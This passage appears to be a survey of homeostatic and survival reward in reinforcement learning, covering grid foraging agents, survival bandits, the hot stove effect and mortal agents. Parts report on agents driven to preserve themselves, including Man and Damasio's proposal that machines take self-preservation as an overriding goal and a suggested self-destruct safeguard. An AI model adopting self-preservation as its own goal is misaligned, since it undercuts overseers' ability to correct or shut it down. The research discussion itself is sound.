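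For the battery alone, this reward is minus the squared distance from the setpoint, divided by 1,000. It penalizes the current drive, which is also the part of homeostatic reward that determines the best policy. The two approaches are so similar because Yoshida chose a bell-shaped survival curve. The survival reward adds a common scale for hunger and poison. Both count by how much they raise the risk of death, so the designer doesn't have to decide separately how bad poison is compared with hunger.

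The objects started on random squares, and each moved to a new one when the agent ate it. B also had a 1 per cent chance of moving at every step. The agent observed its own position, the positions of A and B, what it had just eaten, and which of 20 bands its battery level was in. It learned with Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa in which each prediction error also corrects the estimates for the steps just before it. The learning rate was 0.1, the discount factor 0.95 and λ 0.1, and 1 per cent of the agent's actions were random. Each life began with the battery at 60. After every 1,000 lives, Yoshida stopped the agent's learning and tested it on 1,000 more, comparing it with an agent that always acted at random.

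The random agent did not live past 25 steps. The trained agent's median lifetime grew during training, its battery at death was close to 60, and it ate more of A. It ate a median of zero poisonous objects.

That last result is weaker evidence of learned caution than it seems. A random agent is on B's square about one step in nine and eats one time in five, so it eats poison about once in 45 steps. More than half of random agents that lived for 25 steps would eat none, so their median would also be zero. It is better evidence that the trained agent's median stayed at zero while it lived longer and ate more.

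The world is also small, with at most 38,880 possible observations, and the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every combination of observation and action. What it learns about B in one arrangement of the objects doesn't carry over to another. It doesn't have to recognise B either, because its input always lists the positions of A and B separately. Yoshida compared the agent only with random behaviour, so the experiment shows that survival reward is enough to produce feeding and avoidance here, but not whether it works better than a fixed reward of +1 for A and −1 for B. Yoshida also notes that a reward can be the right one for survival without being the fastest to learn from.

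### What dying is worth

In the derivation, penalties are added up to the horizon even if the agent dies earlier, so death doesn't stop them. In the experiment, the episode ends when the agent dies. Learning algorithms normally count all reward after the end of an episode as zero, and Yoshida sets no other value for death. Zero is also the most an agent could get by staying alive, because no reward in this world is above zero.

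This makes the incentive to live weaker than the name "survival reward" suggests. When the risk in a step is small, the penalty nearly equals the risk, so a 2 per cent chance of dying gives a penalty of 0.0202. If each risk is weighted by the chance that the agent lives long enough to face it, the risks add up to its overall probability of dying. An agent that faces only small risks but is certain to die eventually expects a total reward of about −1, whether it lasts a hundred steps or ten thousand. Discounting gives it a reason to prefer the longer life, because with a discount factor of 0.95, a death a hundred steps away counts for less than 1 per cent of its full weight. The logarithm also discourages large risks by penalising them more than proportionally.

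An agent in Yoshida's grid could not do better by poisoning itself. A bite of poison brings an immediate penalty of 0.69 and halves the chance of facing any later penalty. Even for a hungry agent that will never find food again, that halving reduces expected later penalties by only about 0.4. Under other reward scales, poisoning itself could be the better choice. Suppose every hungry step carried a penalty of 1 and eating an object killed the agent at once without any penalty. An agent that expected to stay hungry forever would then face a discounted total of −20 by living and 0 by eating the object.

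In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this result. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but cannot itself be computed, and a simpler related agent that already knows its true environment. The agents' models of the environment may give probabilities for the next observation that add up to less than 1. If the two possible observations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the chance that no observation follows and the agent is dead. They showed that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying has the same value as entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

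The sign of the rewards then determines how the agent that knows its environment treats death. If rewards are never negative and some available action is worth more than zero, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Subtracting 1 from rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives −0.8 and −0.2, makes no difference to an agent that cannot die, but it turns death from the worst outcome into the best for an agent that can. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a safeguard by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

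Designers usually remedy this in one of two ways. They can give death an explicit penalty, such as the worst penalty in the agent's world repeated forever. In Yoshida's grid, that is 4.29 per step, or about 86 in total after discounting. Alternatively, they can add 4.29 to the reward for every step of life, so that no living state is worse than death. Both remedies favour the same policies, because their totals differ by about 86 however long the agent lives. Either way, the designer has to decide how bad death is compared with discomfort.

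A simpler reward would be +1 for each step alive and nothing after death. Apart from discounting, this measures expected lifetime directly and avoids the logarithm's distortion. But the agent would learn about a danger only when it died of it. Under Yoshida's reward, a bite of poison lowers the reward by 0.69 even if the agent survives it.

Such warnings matter because an agent that judges danger only from its own survival tends to underestimate it. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its world is safe or that it carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it should consider the safe world about eight times as likely, because only 12 per cent of agents would have lasted that long in the dangerous one. It will reach this conclusion even if the world is dangerous. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, on the course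 of action it actually takes, eventually falls to zero whatever the true risk. Only its own death could correct the estimate. AIXI can still believe that a cliff is deadly if it never jumps, because surviving on safe ground gives it no evidence about the cliff. Yoshida's learner avoids the problem because its estimates carry over from one life to the next and its reward directly reflects the danger.

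### When staying alive requires a gamble

The risk aversion that comes from a curved drive can lead an agent to choose an option that kills it. In the earlier example, an agent with a deficit of 5 chose between 1 unit of food for certain and an even chance of 2 units or nothing. Suppose it dies if its deficit is still above 3 after the meal. It will then die if it takes the certain unit, which leaves its deficit at 4, but has an even chance of surviving if it gambles, because 2 units would bring the deficit down to 3. An agent with a squared drive still chooses the certain unit.

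Given the same two options at a deficit of 4, the agent should instead take the certain unit, which lowers its deficit to 3 and saves it. The gamble would kill it half the time.

Ecologists call this the energy-budget rule, which David Stephens set out in 1981. A small bird has to store enough energy by dusk to last the night. It should choose a steady food source if that will provide enough. Otherwise, its only chance is a variable source that might yield more than average. Real animals follow the rule only some of the time. According to *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, some studies have found that foragers avoid variation when their energy budget is positive and seek it when the budget is negative. However, animals almost always prefer variation in how long they must wait for food.

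Survival reward can reproduce the switch if the survival curve has the right shape. Suppose an agent with a deficit above 3 has a 1 per cent chance of surviving the step and any other agent is safe. The certain unit then gives a reward of log 0.01, or −4.6, and the gamble gives half that on average, so the agent gambles. With Yoshida's bell-shaped curve, the reward is a squared distance and always favours the certain unit. This can be the wrong choice. If the survival probability is exp(−deficit² / 10), a much narrower version of that curve, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of surviving the next step with the certain unit and 24 per cent with the gamble. It still takes the certain unit, because the average reward is −1.6 for the certain unit and −1.7 for the gamble. This happens because the substitution made in the derivation gives too much weight to the worse outcome of the gamble. In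 Yoshida's own grid, the same conflict can arise when the battery is below about 38.

### Finding the safe option in a single life

The agent in these examples knows the odds, but an animal has to learn them while its reserves run down, and it cannot learn from previous deaths. Filipo Perotto and three colleagues formulated this as a mathematical problem, the survival bandit, in *Open Problem* (2019). A bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In the survival version, wins and losses change the player's budget, and the game ends if the budget runs out.

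If every play wins or loses 1 unit, one arm's chance of keeping the player in the game forever is

1 − ((1 − w) / w)^b

where w is the probability of winning and b is the budget. The formula holds for w above one half, and otherwise ruin is certain. With a budget of 10 and an arm that wins 55 per cent of the time, the chance of lasting forever is about 87 per cent.

In *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* (2021), Perotto, Vakili and colleagues tested standard learning methods on ten arms whose chances of winning ranged from 45 to 55 per cent. The player began with a budget of 10 and played up to 5,000 rounds. The results are averages over 2,000 repetitions. Relative regret in the table combines losses from poor choices and from ruin, on a scale from 0 for always playing the best arm to 1 for always playing the worst.

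| Method | Share that survived | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|
| always the best arm | 0.86 | 0 |
| best arm so far, with 10% random plays | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| best average so far | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| UCB1 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| random arm | 0.12 | 0.98 |

Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. UCB1 favours arms that it has tried less often. Both learn well when ruin is impossible, but here UCB1 spent so much of its budget on early exploration that it survived no more often than a player who always chose the weakest profitable arm. Perotto and colleagues conclude that simple methods survive better than sophisticated ones. Their regret figures support simple methods more clearly than their survival figures do, because Thompson sampling survived about as often as the best simple method.

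In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) proved that no strategy is best for every set of arms. They looked instead for strategies that no other strategy can beat on some sets of arms without doing worse on others. To keep the risk of ruin low, they divide the budget among the arms and stop playing an arm once it has lost its share, so the player is ruined only if every arm loses its share. Suppose one of two arms wins 55 per cent of the time, the other loses on average, and the player splits a budget of 10 equally between them. The chance of ruin is then 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a player who knows the good arm from the start.

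Riou and colleagues also allow plays that neither win nor lose, in which case the safest arm may not be the most profitable. An arm that wins 20 per cent of the time and loses 5 per cent gains an average of 0.15 units per play, while one that wins 60 per cent and loses 40 per cent gains 0.20. With a budget of 5 units, however, the first arm ruins the player in about one game in a thousand and the second in about one in eight. The best strategy they found plays safe while the budget is small and explores more freely each time the budget passes a new threshold.

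This is consistent with the energy-budget rule, under which a hungry animal should gamble, because the safe options differ. Riou and colleagues assume that at least one arm gives the player a chance of lasting forever, and an unlucky player with a small budget can still recover by playing it. The bird gambles because its safe option cannot keep it alive until morning. An animal or player with low reserves should be cautious if the safe option is enough to live on, and take risks if it isn't.

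### Later mortal agents

An agent that must find the safe option within one life needs to learn quickly from what has just happened. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) proposes giving a homeostatic agent this ability through a recurrent neural network, which retains a memory of earlier steps. The network would receive what the agent sees, its latest action and its internal state. Jane Wang and colleagues had already shown that similar networks, trained over many tasks, can adapt to a new task through their memory alone. These networks behave as if they contained a model of the task, although nobody trained them to build one. Horibe and Yoshida suggest that the need to avoid death could produce such an implicit world model in their agent, along with something like curiosity, which designers usually add by rewarding novelty. They report no experiment,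 so the emergence described in the title is a hypothesis.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, did build a mortal agent. It starts with 350 units of health, never regains any and dies at zero. In each encounter it takes four hits from its environment, and a hit does twice as much damage near death as at full health. If it stayed silent and nobody protected it, it would last about 60 encounters. Its drive is the amount of expected life it has lost:

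drive = expected remaining life at full health − expected remaining life now

Both terms assume that the agent will stay silent and unprotected. The reward is the fall in drive, as in homeostatic reward, but here drive never falls. The undiscounted rewards over a whole life always add up to the same total, because every life ends at zero health. The agent still tries to slow its decline because it looks only one encounter ahead and chooses the action that should leave it with the most expected life.

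In each encounter, a partner makes a request in either polite or businesslike language. The agent can refuse silently and lose no health, refuse and appeal for protection and lose a little, or answer with either an appeal or an offer of exchange and lose more. A partner that grants protection blocks all four hits. In some groups, partners tend to grant it for appeals after polite requests and for offers of exchange after businesslike ones, while in others they do the reverse. The agent has an exact model of its own body but must learn how partners respond. It is not a language model, and a fixed program turns its chosen action into text, so the experiment provides no evidence about self-preservation in language models.

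Chen and Chen ran two sets of 200 agents through up to 60 encounters each and then tested variations on them.

- Agents that used what they had learned about phrasing and partners lived 1.4 and 1.6 encounters longer in the two sets than agents that ignored these differences, a gain of between 5 and 6 per cent.
- When a partner behaved unlike the others, agents that learned about that partner individually lived 3.1 and 3.4 encounters longer than agents that relied on the group's behaviour.
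- Chen and Chen changed an agent's health from a level that gave it 50 more encounters to one that gave it a single encounter, and measured how much its choices shifted. Hiding its health from the decision reduced the shift by about 0.05, on a scale where 1 means completely different behaviour.

The gains in lifetime come from social knowledge, since the agents on both sides of those comparisons could sense their health. Health has a small effect, probably because of the damage formula. Frailty increases the harm from speaking and the damage that protection prevents by the same factor, so the best action hardly changes until the agent is close to death. The effect of having 2 encounters left instead of 50 was even smaller, about 0.016.

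In another test, Chen and Chen let some agents suffer damage within each encounter but restored their health before the next, and kept other agents' health constant, so a good reply no longer improved an agent's health in the next encounter. They also switched both groups to an external reward of 4 points for protection minus the cost of the action. Both groups still learned which replies won protection. Because the test changed both the reward and the permanence of damage, it cannot show how much each change contributed to the difference in behaviour.

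Chen and Chen's drive also leads to a different attitude to risk than a squared deficit does. A unit of health adds about a quarter of an encounter to expected remaining life at full health, but only an eighth near death, because a frail body loses health faster. Away from the point of death, an agent that maximises expected remaining life should therefore slightly prefer an uncertain loss to a certain loss equal to its average. This preference comes from the way the body decays, not from the exponents of a drive function. However, Chen and Chen chose the rate of decay, and they tested only one body, whose health can never recover.

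## Learning which objects to eat and which to avoid

An animal can see a berry's colour or smell it, but has to guess what eating it will do to its body. The objects in Yoshida's two-object grid were labelled, so the agent did not have to guess. Without such labels, an agent has to learn which effect each cue predicts.

Every meeting with an object then follows the same course. The agent observes a cue, such as a brown cap, and estimates what an object with that cue would do to its body. It weighs eating against declining, given its internal state, and chooses. If it eats, it experiences the true effect and corrects its estimate, for example by

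new estimate = old estimate + α × (true effect − old estimate)

where α is again the learning rate. If it declines, it finds out nothing and the estimate stays as it was.

### The eat-or-decline threshold

Suppose an object is food with probability p and otherwise poison. Eating pays better than declining, on average, when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

where the benefit and the harm are the gain from food and the loss from poison, both compared with declining. The agent should therefore eat when

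p > harm / (benefit + harm)

If food does as much good as poison does harm, the agent should eat an object only when the probability that it is food is above 50 per cent. If the poison does nine times as much harm as the food does good, this threshold is 90 per cent, and the agent should turn down many objects that are probably food.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used a task in which an agent meets one mushroom at a time and either eats it or declines. The mushrooms come from a public data set, which *Bayesian Learning of Neural Network Architectures* (2019) reports has more than 8,000 specimens. The agent receives each mushroom as a list of categories, so it does not have to pick out features from a picture. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 half the time and 5 the other half, an average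 of −15. Declining gives 0. Eating therefore has a positive expected reward only when the probability that the mushroom is edible exceeds 15 / (5 + 15), or 75 per cent.

Half of all bites of poisonous mushrooms give the same reward as food, so one good meal is only weak evidence that a kind of mushroom is edible. An agent that starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a kind is edible should raise it to 67 per cent after one good meal and 80 per cent after two, so it needs two to cross the threshold. A single loss of 35 shows that the kind is poisonous, since no edible mushroom causes one.

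These rewards are specified externally and don't depend on how much the agent has eaten, so it earns the same reward for the thousandth mushroom as for the first. In a body with needs, the benefit and the harm change with the agent's reserves, and so does the threshold. Under the squared drive from the earlier examples, if food supplies 2 units and poison removes 3, then at a deficit of d the food reduces the drive by 4d − 4 and the poison increases it by 6d + 9.

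| Deficit | Benefit of food | Harm of poison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 21 | 84% |
| 5 | 16 | 39 | 71% |
| 10 | 36 | 69 | 66% |
| 20 | 76 | 129 | 63% |

The agent's threshold stays above 60 per cent no matter how hungry the agent gets. An agent that simply weighed a loss of 3 units against a gain of 2 would have a threshold of 60 per cent.

Close to death, the threshold should move much more sharply. Suppose the agent burns 1 unit per step and dies when its deficit exceeds 12. At a deficit of 10, eating poison would kill it, while declining the object would leave it alive at 11 with another chance to find safer food, so it should be much more careful than the table suggests. At a deficit of 12, declining and eating poison both kill it, so it should eat anything that has any chance of being food. The squared drive produces neither change, because it rises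 smoothly through the point of death.

### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on a hot stove, or on a cold one. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* credits this remark as the first description of the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that the effect follows from repeating what has worked. A learner that does this becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

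For example, suppose a berry supplies 1 unit of energy six times in ten and drains 1 unit otherwise. It is worth eating because it yields an average gain of 0.2 units. Each agent tracks the average of its own results and eats the berry unless that average is below zero.

| Agent | Results | Average after each berry | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1 | never eats the berry again |
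| Second | +1, −1, −1 | 1, 0, −0.33 | never eats the berry again |
| Third | +1, +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1, 1, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 | keeps eating |

An agent stops eating the berry as soon as its bad berries outnumber its good ones, so the formula for ruin in the survival bandit applies with a budget of 1. Four agents in ten get a bad first berry and stop at once, and others stop later. If the agents keep encountering the berry indefinitely, two in three eventually refuse a food that would have nourished them.

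If the odds are reversed, so that the berry does harm six times in ten, all the agents eventually reject it. An agent with a lucky start overestimates the berry's value, but it keeps eating the berry until enough bad results correct the estimate. Underestimates persist because an agent that avoids a berry gets no new results from it.

The bias can arise even when an animal only partly avoids a plant. An animal looking for one plant will come across some of another, so it still learns a little about a plant it dislikes. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that a learner underestimates an option on average even if it only samples less, rather than stopping, after a poor start. In his example, the option is worth zero on average and its payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average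 above zero, but only once more if they don't. The final estimate averages −0.14, and 59 per cent of learners end up below the true value. On average, ten more tries shrink an initial estimate of +1 to about +0.17, while one more try raises an initial estimate of −1 only to −0.67.

Careful reasoning reduces the problem but does not remove it. Denrell considers learners that apply probability theory correctly and allow for the size of their samples. Their beliefs are right when averaged across all learners, but under his assumptions most of them still underestimate a typical option, and a minority with a much higher opinion of it offsets them. *Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) extends the argument to learners who know how their sample came about, and proves that systematic errors can arise even then, provided the learner samples for the payoffs and not only to gain information.

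People show the same asymmetry. In the computer game described in Fazio's *BeanFest*, players meet beans that range from round to oblong and have one to ten speckles. Players gain from selecting some types of bean and lose from selecting others. Fazio, Eiser and Shook found in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* that players learned the bad beans better than the good ones. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003) reproduced this in *Connectionist simulation of attitude learning* with a neural network that updated its connections only when it approached an object. The network learned to recognise bad objects but failed to recognise some of the good ones.

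The effect also makes it harder to infer a curved drive from risk avoidance. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) shows that a learner with no aversion to risk can learn to prefer a certain reward to a gamble with the same average reward. An agent that avoids a variable food may therefore have a curved drive, an unlucky history, or both. Keramati and Gutkin's agent learned by trial and error to prefer the safe compartment, so its sampling may also have contributed to that preference.

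### When caution is worth its price

The loss from wrongly avoiding a good food grows with the number of times the agent will encounter it later. Suppose an agent in Blundell and colleagues' task finds a kind of mushroom it has never eaten, which is equally likely to be edible or poisonous. The average reward for one bite is −5, so an agent that looks only one bite ahead will decline every time and never learn whether the mushroom is edible.

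A more patient agent could keep eating that kind until its first loss of 35, and then stop. If the mushroom is poisonous, the agent takes two bites on average and loses about 30 in total. If it is edible, the agent earns 5 at every meeting. The expected gain from this trial is barely positive if the agent will meet the mushroom six times. With five meetings or fewer, declining from the start is the best choice given what the agent knows, even if the mushroom is in fact edible.

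Discounting has the same effect as a short future. For an agent that meets the mushroom at every step, trying it is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.8. If the mushroom turns up every tenth step, a discount factor of 0.95 isn't enough, because each meeting then counts for only 60 per cent of the one before. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, find that the best strategy under discounting sometimes settles for an objectively worse option. They also find that Thompson sampling and UCB-type methods, which usually do well on long-run performance, can do badly when rewards are discounted.

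Watching an agent refuse a food does not show whether it has good reason to avoid the food or only had bad luck with it. To tell which, an observer needs to know the odds the agent faced when it stopped eating the food and how many times it could expect to encounter it.

### Exploration, and mistakes that kill

The usual remedy for the hot stove effect is exploration. Blundell and colleagues compared four agents on their mushroom task. Each had a neural network that took in a mushroom's features and a possible action, and predicted the reward. Three agents chose the action with the higher predicted reward but acted at random 0, 1 or 5 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. The fourth used Thompson sampling. It kept a range of plausible strengths for each connection in its network, rather than a single value, and drew new strengths before every choice. When the agent has little data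 on a mushroom, some draws predict a high reward, so it eats. As evidence accumulates, the predictions vary less from draw to draw and the agent experiments less.

The agent without random choices ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps, then suddenly began to eat and did much better. It had no new experience of eating that could explain the change. Blundell and colleagues suggest that the network's shared connections were responsible, because training on one case also shifts the predictions for others. An agent with a separate table entry for every mushroom could not have changed in this way. The agent with 5 per cent random choices seemed to explore too much. The Thompson-sampling agent tried both actions from the beginning and soon made almost no mistakes. These results are averages over five runs of a single task.

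No mushroom in that task can kill the agent. If one bite of poison were fatal, random choices would be very dangerous, because the agent makes them without using what it already knows. An agent that acts at random 5 per cent of the time, with an equal chance of eating or declining, eats a known poison 2.5 per cent of the times it meets one. It would have a 92 per cent chance of dying within 100 such meetings. Reducing the random share to 1 per cent would still leave a 39 per cent chance.

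Thompson sampling avoids this waste because it stops testing an object once the evidence against it is strong. But if an agent can identify a deadly poison only by eating it, it still has to die once to learn this, and only a simulated agent can use that knowledge in later episodes.

Smaller bites help when the harm depends on the dose. With the squared drive and a deficit of 5, eating a whole portion of the poison in the table gives a reward of −39, while eating a third of a portion gives −11. The agent learns nearly as much from the small bite if it can detect so slight a change in its body and the bite doesn't impair its ability to learn.

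The agent can also choose when to explore. In a second study, Eiser and colleagues separated the part of the model that learned values from the part that chose actions, and biased the second part towards approaching objects even when energy was high. The asymmetry between good and bad objects disappeared. By contrast, the threshold in the table makes agents explore more when they are hungry. Finding food benefits an agent most at that point, but a mistake is less dangerous when it is well fed.

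According to Denrell and March, the effect is also weaker when a learner learns more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. Such a learner is less discouraged by one bad result, but it also persists longer with options that really are poor.

### When taste misleads the agent

So far, the agent has experienced an object's true effect as soon as it eats. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, taste provides only an estimate, K̂, of the true effect K. The reward depends on the estimate,

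r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body changes by the true effect, from H to H + K. The two can come apart, and Keramati and Gutkin use saccharin as an example. It tastes sweet, so the estimate is positive, but it contains no energy.

The table below applies their formula to three sweet substances with the squared drive. Each tastes like 2 units of energy. Sugar supplies those 2 units, saccharin supplies nothing, and a sweet poison removes 3. The agent starts with a deficit of 5, and the table leaves out metabolism.

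| Portion | Sugar: deficit before, reward | Saccharin: deficit before, reward | Sweet poison: deficit before, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, +16 | 5, +16 | 5, +16 |
| 2 | 3, +8 | 5, +16 | 8, +28 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 5, +16 | 11, +40 |

Sugar becomes less rewarding as it reduces the agent's hunger. Saccharin doesn't reduce hunger, so its reward never falls, and an agent that simply collects reward would prefer it to sugar and slowly starve. The poison is worse, because each portion makes the agent hungrier and so raises the reward for the next. The proof that seeking reward keeps the body stable therefore holds only while the taste-based estimates are right on average, a condition that Keramati and Gutkin state.

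An agent can also make the opposite error and treat something useful as worthless. In a 1969 experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked more slowly as its thirst faded. The second group never switched, although the yellow key would have relieved its thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents behaved the same way, but the modellers had set the estimate to zero for water that bypassed the mouth. The simulation therefore shows that their explanation is consistent with the data, but does not test where the estimate comes from.

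The same experiments support the theory's other claim, that satiety depends on the true effect. When McFarland divided the water between mouth and stomach in different proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount. The simulated agents also stopped at the same total, but those that tasted only half the water responded more slowly and took longer to reach it. Keramati and Gutkin predict that real animals will show this difference in speed.

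They suggest that taste estimates come from evolution or earlier learning, and that experience can update them. To lower its estimate for saccharin, the agent would have to sense that its energy had not risen and connect this with the taste. With a learning rate of 0.1, about seven portions would halve the estimate. A new form of the hot stove effect then appears, because an agent that avoids a nourishing root for its bitter taste gets no evidence to correct its error. It can still correct its estimates of foods that taste better than they are, since it keeps eating them.

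Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for food rich in fat, sugar or salt. An agent that started 50 units below its setpoint returned to the setpoint when it ate ordinary food, but settled above it when it ate food with the same energy content and the bonus. The agent overeats because part of its reward is specified externally instead of coming from its body.

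### Foods that change their value

Even an accurate fixed estimate fails when the meaning of a cue changes. Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller simulated an early case in 1991. Simple creatures could eat or ignore the food and poison that drifted past them. Smell distinguished food from poison in the same way everywhere, but unreliably. Colour was reliable throughout a creature's life, but the colour that marked food in some places marked poison in others, so a creature could not inherit the right response to it. Creatures could instead inherit a connection that let them learn the local meaning of colour from the accompanying smells.

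If smell is right 75 per cent of the time, for example, a creature that relies on smell alone misjudges one object in four. A creature that goes by the majority of its first five smells has about a 90 per cent chance of working out what the colours mean, and if it does, it makes no more mistakes. It learns the colours from smell rather than from the effects of eating, so one bad meal need not put it off a colour.

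In *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) let the values of food ingredients change within an agent's lifetime. Each piece of food mixed nourishing and poisonous ingredients. At every step, the ingredients had a small chance of switching to a second set of values, which in the most extreme version reversed every value. A genetic algorithm selected how fast the agents learned and which learning rule they used by copying the best tenth of the agents into the next generation and filling the remaining places with mutated copies of them.

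Among agents that stayed in one place and judged the food they received, selection favoured faster learning when the two sets of values differed more, and slower learning when the feedback was noisier. Learning speed rose and then fell as switches became more frequent. When switches were rare, slow and steady learning was enough. When they were very frequent, an agent that tried to follow them was always out of date, and the best policy was to learn little or nothing and rely on the average of the two sets. For agents that had to predict a food's value, the algorithm arrived at a familiar rule:

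change in an ingredient's weight = learning rate × amount of the ingredient × (true value − predicted value)

Agents that had to choose whether to eat evolved a different rule, although little else about the task had changed. However, the stationary agents received feedback on the true value of every food, including those they declined. This feedback removes the hot stove effect, so the experiment shows when it helps to keep learning but not how an agent can learn about foods it refuses.

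Giannakakis and colleagues also placed agents in a flat world where they had to move to reach food. After about 100 generations, the agents approached good food and avoided bad food. In one agent, the learned weights had the wrong sign, so the part of the network that evaluated food rated nourishing ingredients as bad and poisonous ones as good. The agent still ate well because the part that controlled its movements had evolved to steer it towards food rated bad and away from food rated good, so the ratings alone would have been a misleading guide to what it preferred.

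In both experiments, selection rewarded food value directly. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, used homeostatic reward in a task where the location of food changes. At each step the agent can rest or try one of three arms, only one of which holds food. That arm delivers food with probability 0.9, and the food moves with probability 0.01 per step. The agent loses 0.05 units of energy per step and gains 0.12 from a meal. Its energy setpoint is 0, its drive is the square of its energy level, and it dies if its energy rises above 1 or falls below −1.

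Starting at the setpoint, an agent that finds no food lasts about 20 steps. One that eats at every opportunity dies of surplus just as quickly, so a healthy agent visits the right arm a little under half the time. The food moves about 20 times in a full life of 2,000 steps, and the agent must notice each move before its reserves run out. The right arm fails one time in ten, so a single failure is weak evidence that the food has moved. If the arm has just delivered food, and the food always moves to a different arm, the chance that it has moved is only 9 per cent after one failure, about 53 per cent after two in a row, and 92 per cent after three. The agent must also return to arms that have failed before, since any of them may hold food again.

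Yoshida gave the agent a recurrent network, the kind of memory that Horibe and Yoshida had proposed for mortal agents, and trained it over many lives. During the tests, the network's connections stayed fixed, so an agent could adapt only through what it remembered. Agents that received their energy level and their latest action followed the food from arm to arm and lived much longer than agents that received only their energy level. The second group survived only when the food happened to stay in one place, probably because an agent that didn't know which arm it had just tried couldn't tell which arm had fed it.

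Agents that received their last four energy readings did better than agents that received only one. Homeostatic reward depends on the change between two readings, so a network with several readings can calculate the reward it has just earned. A comparison agent that received its latest action and reward directly learned fastest. All the agents had the same homeostatic reward, and the task required no perceptual choice because the arms differed only in position. The agents that survived differed from those that starved in the information they had about their own recent past.

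## Objects that alter the learner itself

In most of the experiments so far, an object changed the agent's body, which affected the learner through a reward or an energy reading. An object can also act on the learner directly, for instance by making it learn faster or slower.

The idea grew out of a broader proposal by two neuroscientists, Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They proposed that a machine should have self-preservation as an overriding goal of its own and regulate its internal state as organisms do. They objected that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without specifying whose goals they are. Data has meaning for a machine with something at stake, because what it perceives affects whether it will keep working. By contrast, if an ordinary program that sorts images of digits confuses a 3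 with an 8, the error matters only to the people who use it.

Man and Damasio looked to soft robotics for suitable bodies. They expected the resulting machines to have an equivalent of feelings and to work better across a range of environments. In a later interview with Science News, *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio said that robots currently lack the "bit of vulnerability" they would need to be conscious.

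In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) put vulnerability into a much simpler system, whose internal state is its learning rate. The system has no robot body and no feelings, so it can test only the claim about better performance.

### How the classifier regulates its learning rate

The system is a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. During training it guesses which digit an image shows, receives the correct label, and adjusts each of its connections by the rule

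new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

A weight's gradient measures how much the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. A high learning rate makes the network learn new information quickly but also overwrite what it learned earlier. A low rate preserves old knowledge and averages out misleading examples.

Normally the designer sets the learning rate or a schedule for it. In Man and colleagues' network, the digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and the digits 5 to 9 raise it, provided that the network "ingests" them. In their example, the rate starts at 0.005, each ingested digit changes it by a tenth of that starting value, or 0.0005, and the network makes one decision for every 100 images. A decision takes four steps:

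1. The network classifies the current image, say as a 7. Ingesting a 7 would raise the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0055.
2. It simulates its own training on recent images twice, once at 0.005 and once at 0.0055.
3. It compares how accurately the two simulated versions classify those stored images.
4. If the version with the higher rate does better, the network ingests the 7 and continues at 0.0055. Otherwise it declines the digit and stays at 0.005.

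Whether either group of digits acts as food or poison depends on the network's current learning rate. A 7 helps a network that needs to learn faster and harms one that is already learning too fast, just as the value of a meal depends on hunger. But the learning rate has no setpoint, and the network has no drive to reduce. It evaluates each change only by the accuracy that follows.

This network tests each digit in simulation and rejects those that would make it less accurate, whereas an agent in Yoshida's grid had to eat the poison to discover its effect. The network keeps no record of which digits helped, so it repeats the calculation each time instead of learning to avoid harmful digits.

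### When the labels change

Man and colleagues expected self-regulation to help most under *concept shift*, a change over time in the relationship between data and labels. In their version, two labels swap. If 3 and 8 swap, an image of a three now has the correct label 8, and the network has to unlearn the old association. The effects swap as well, so the shape that used to lower the learning rate now raises it. (If 3 and 4 swap, both shapes still lower the rate. Of the 45 possible swaps, 25 change the effects.)

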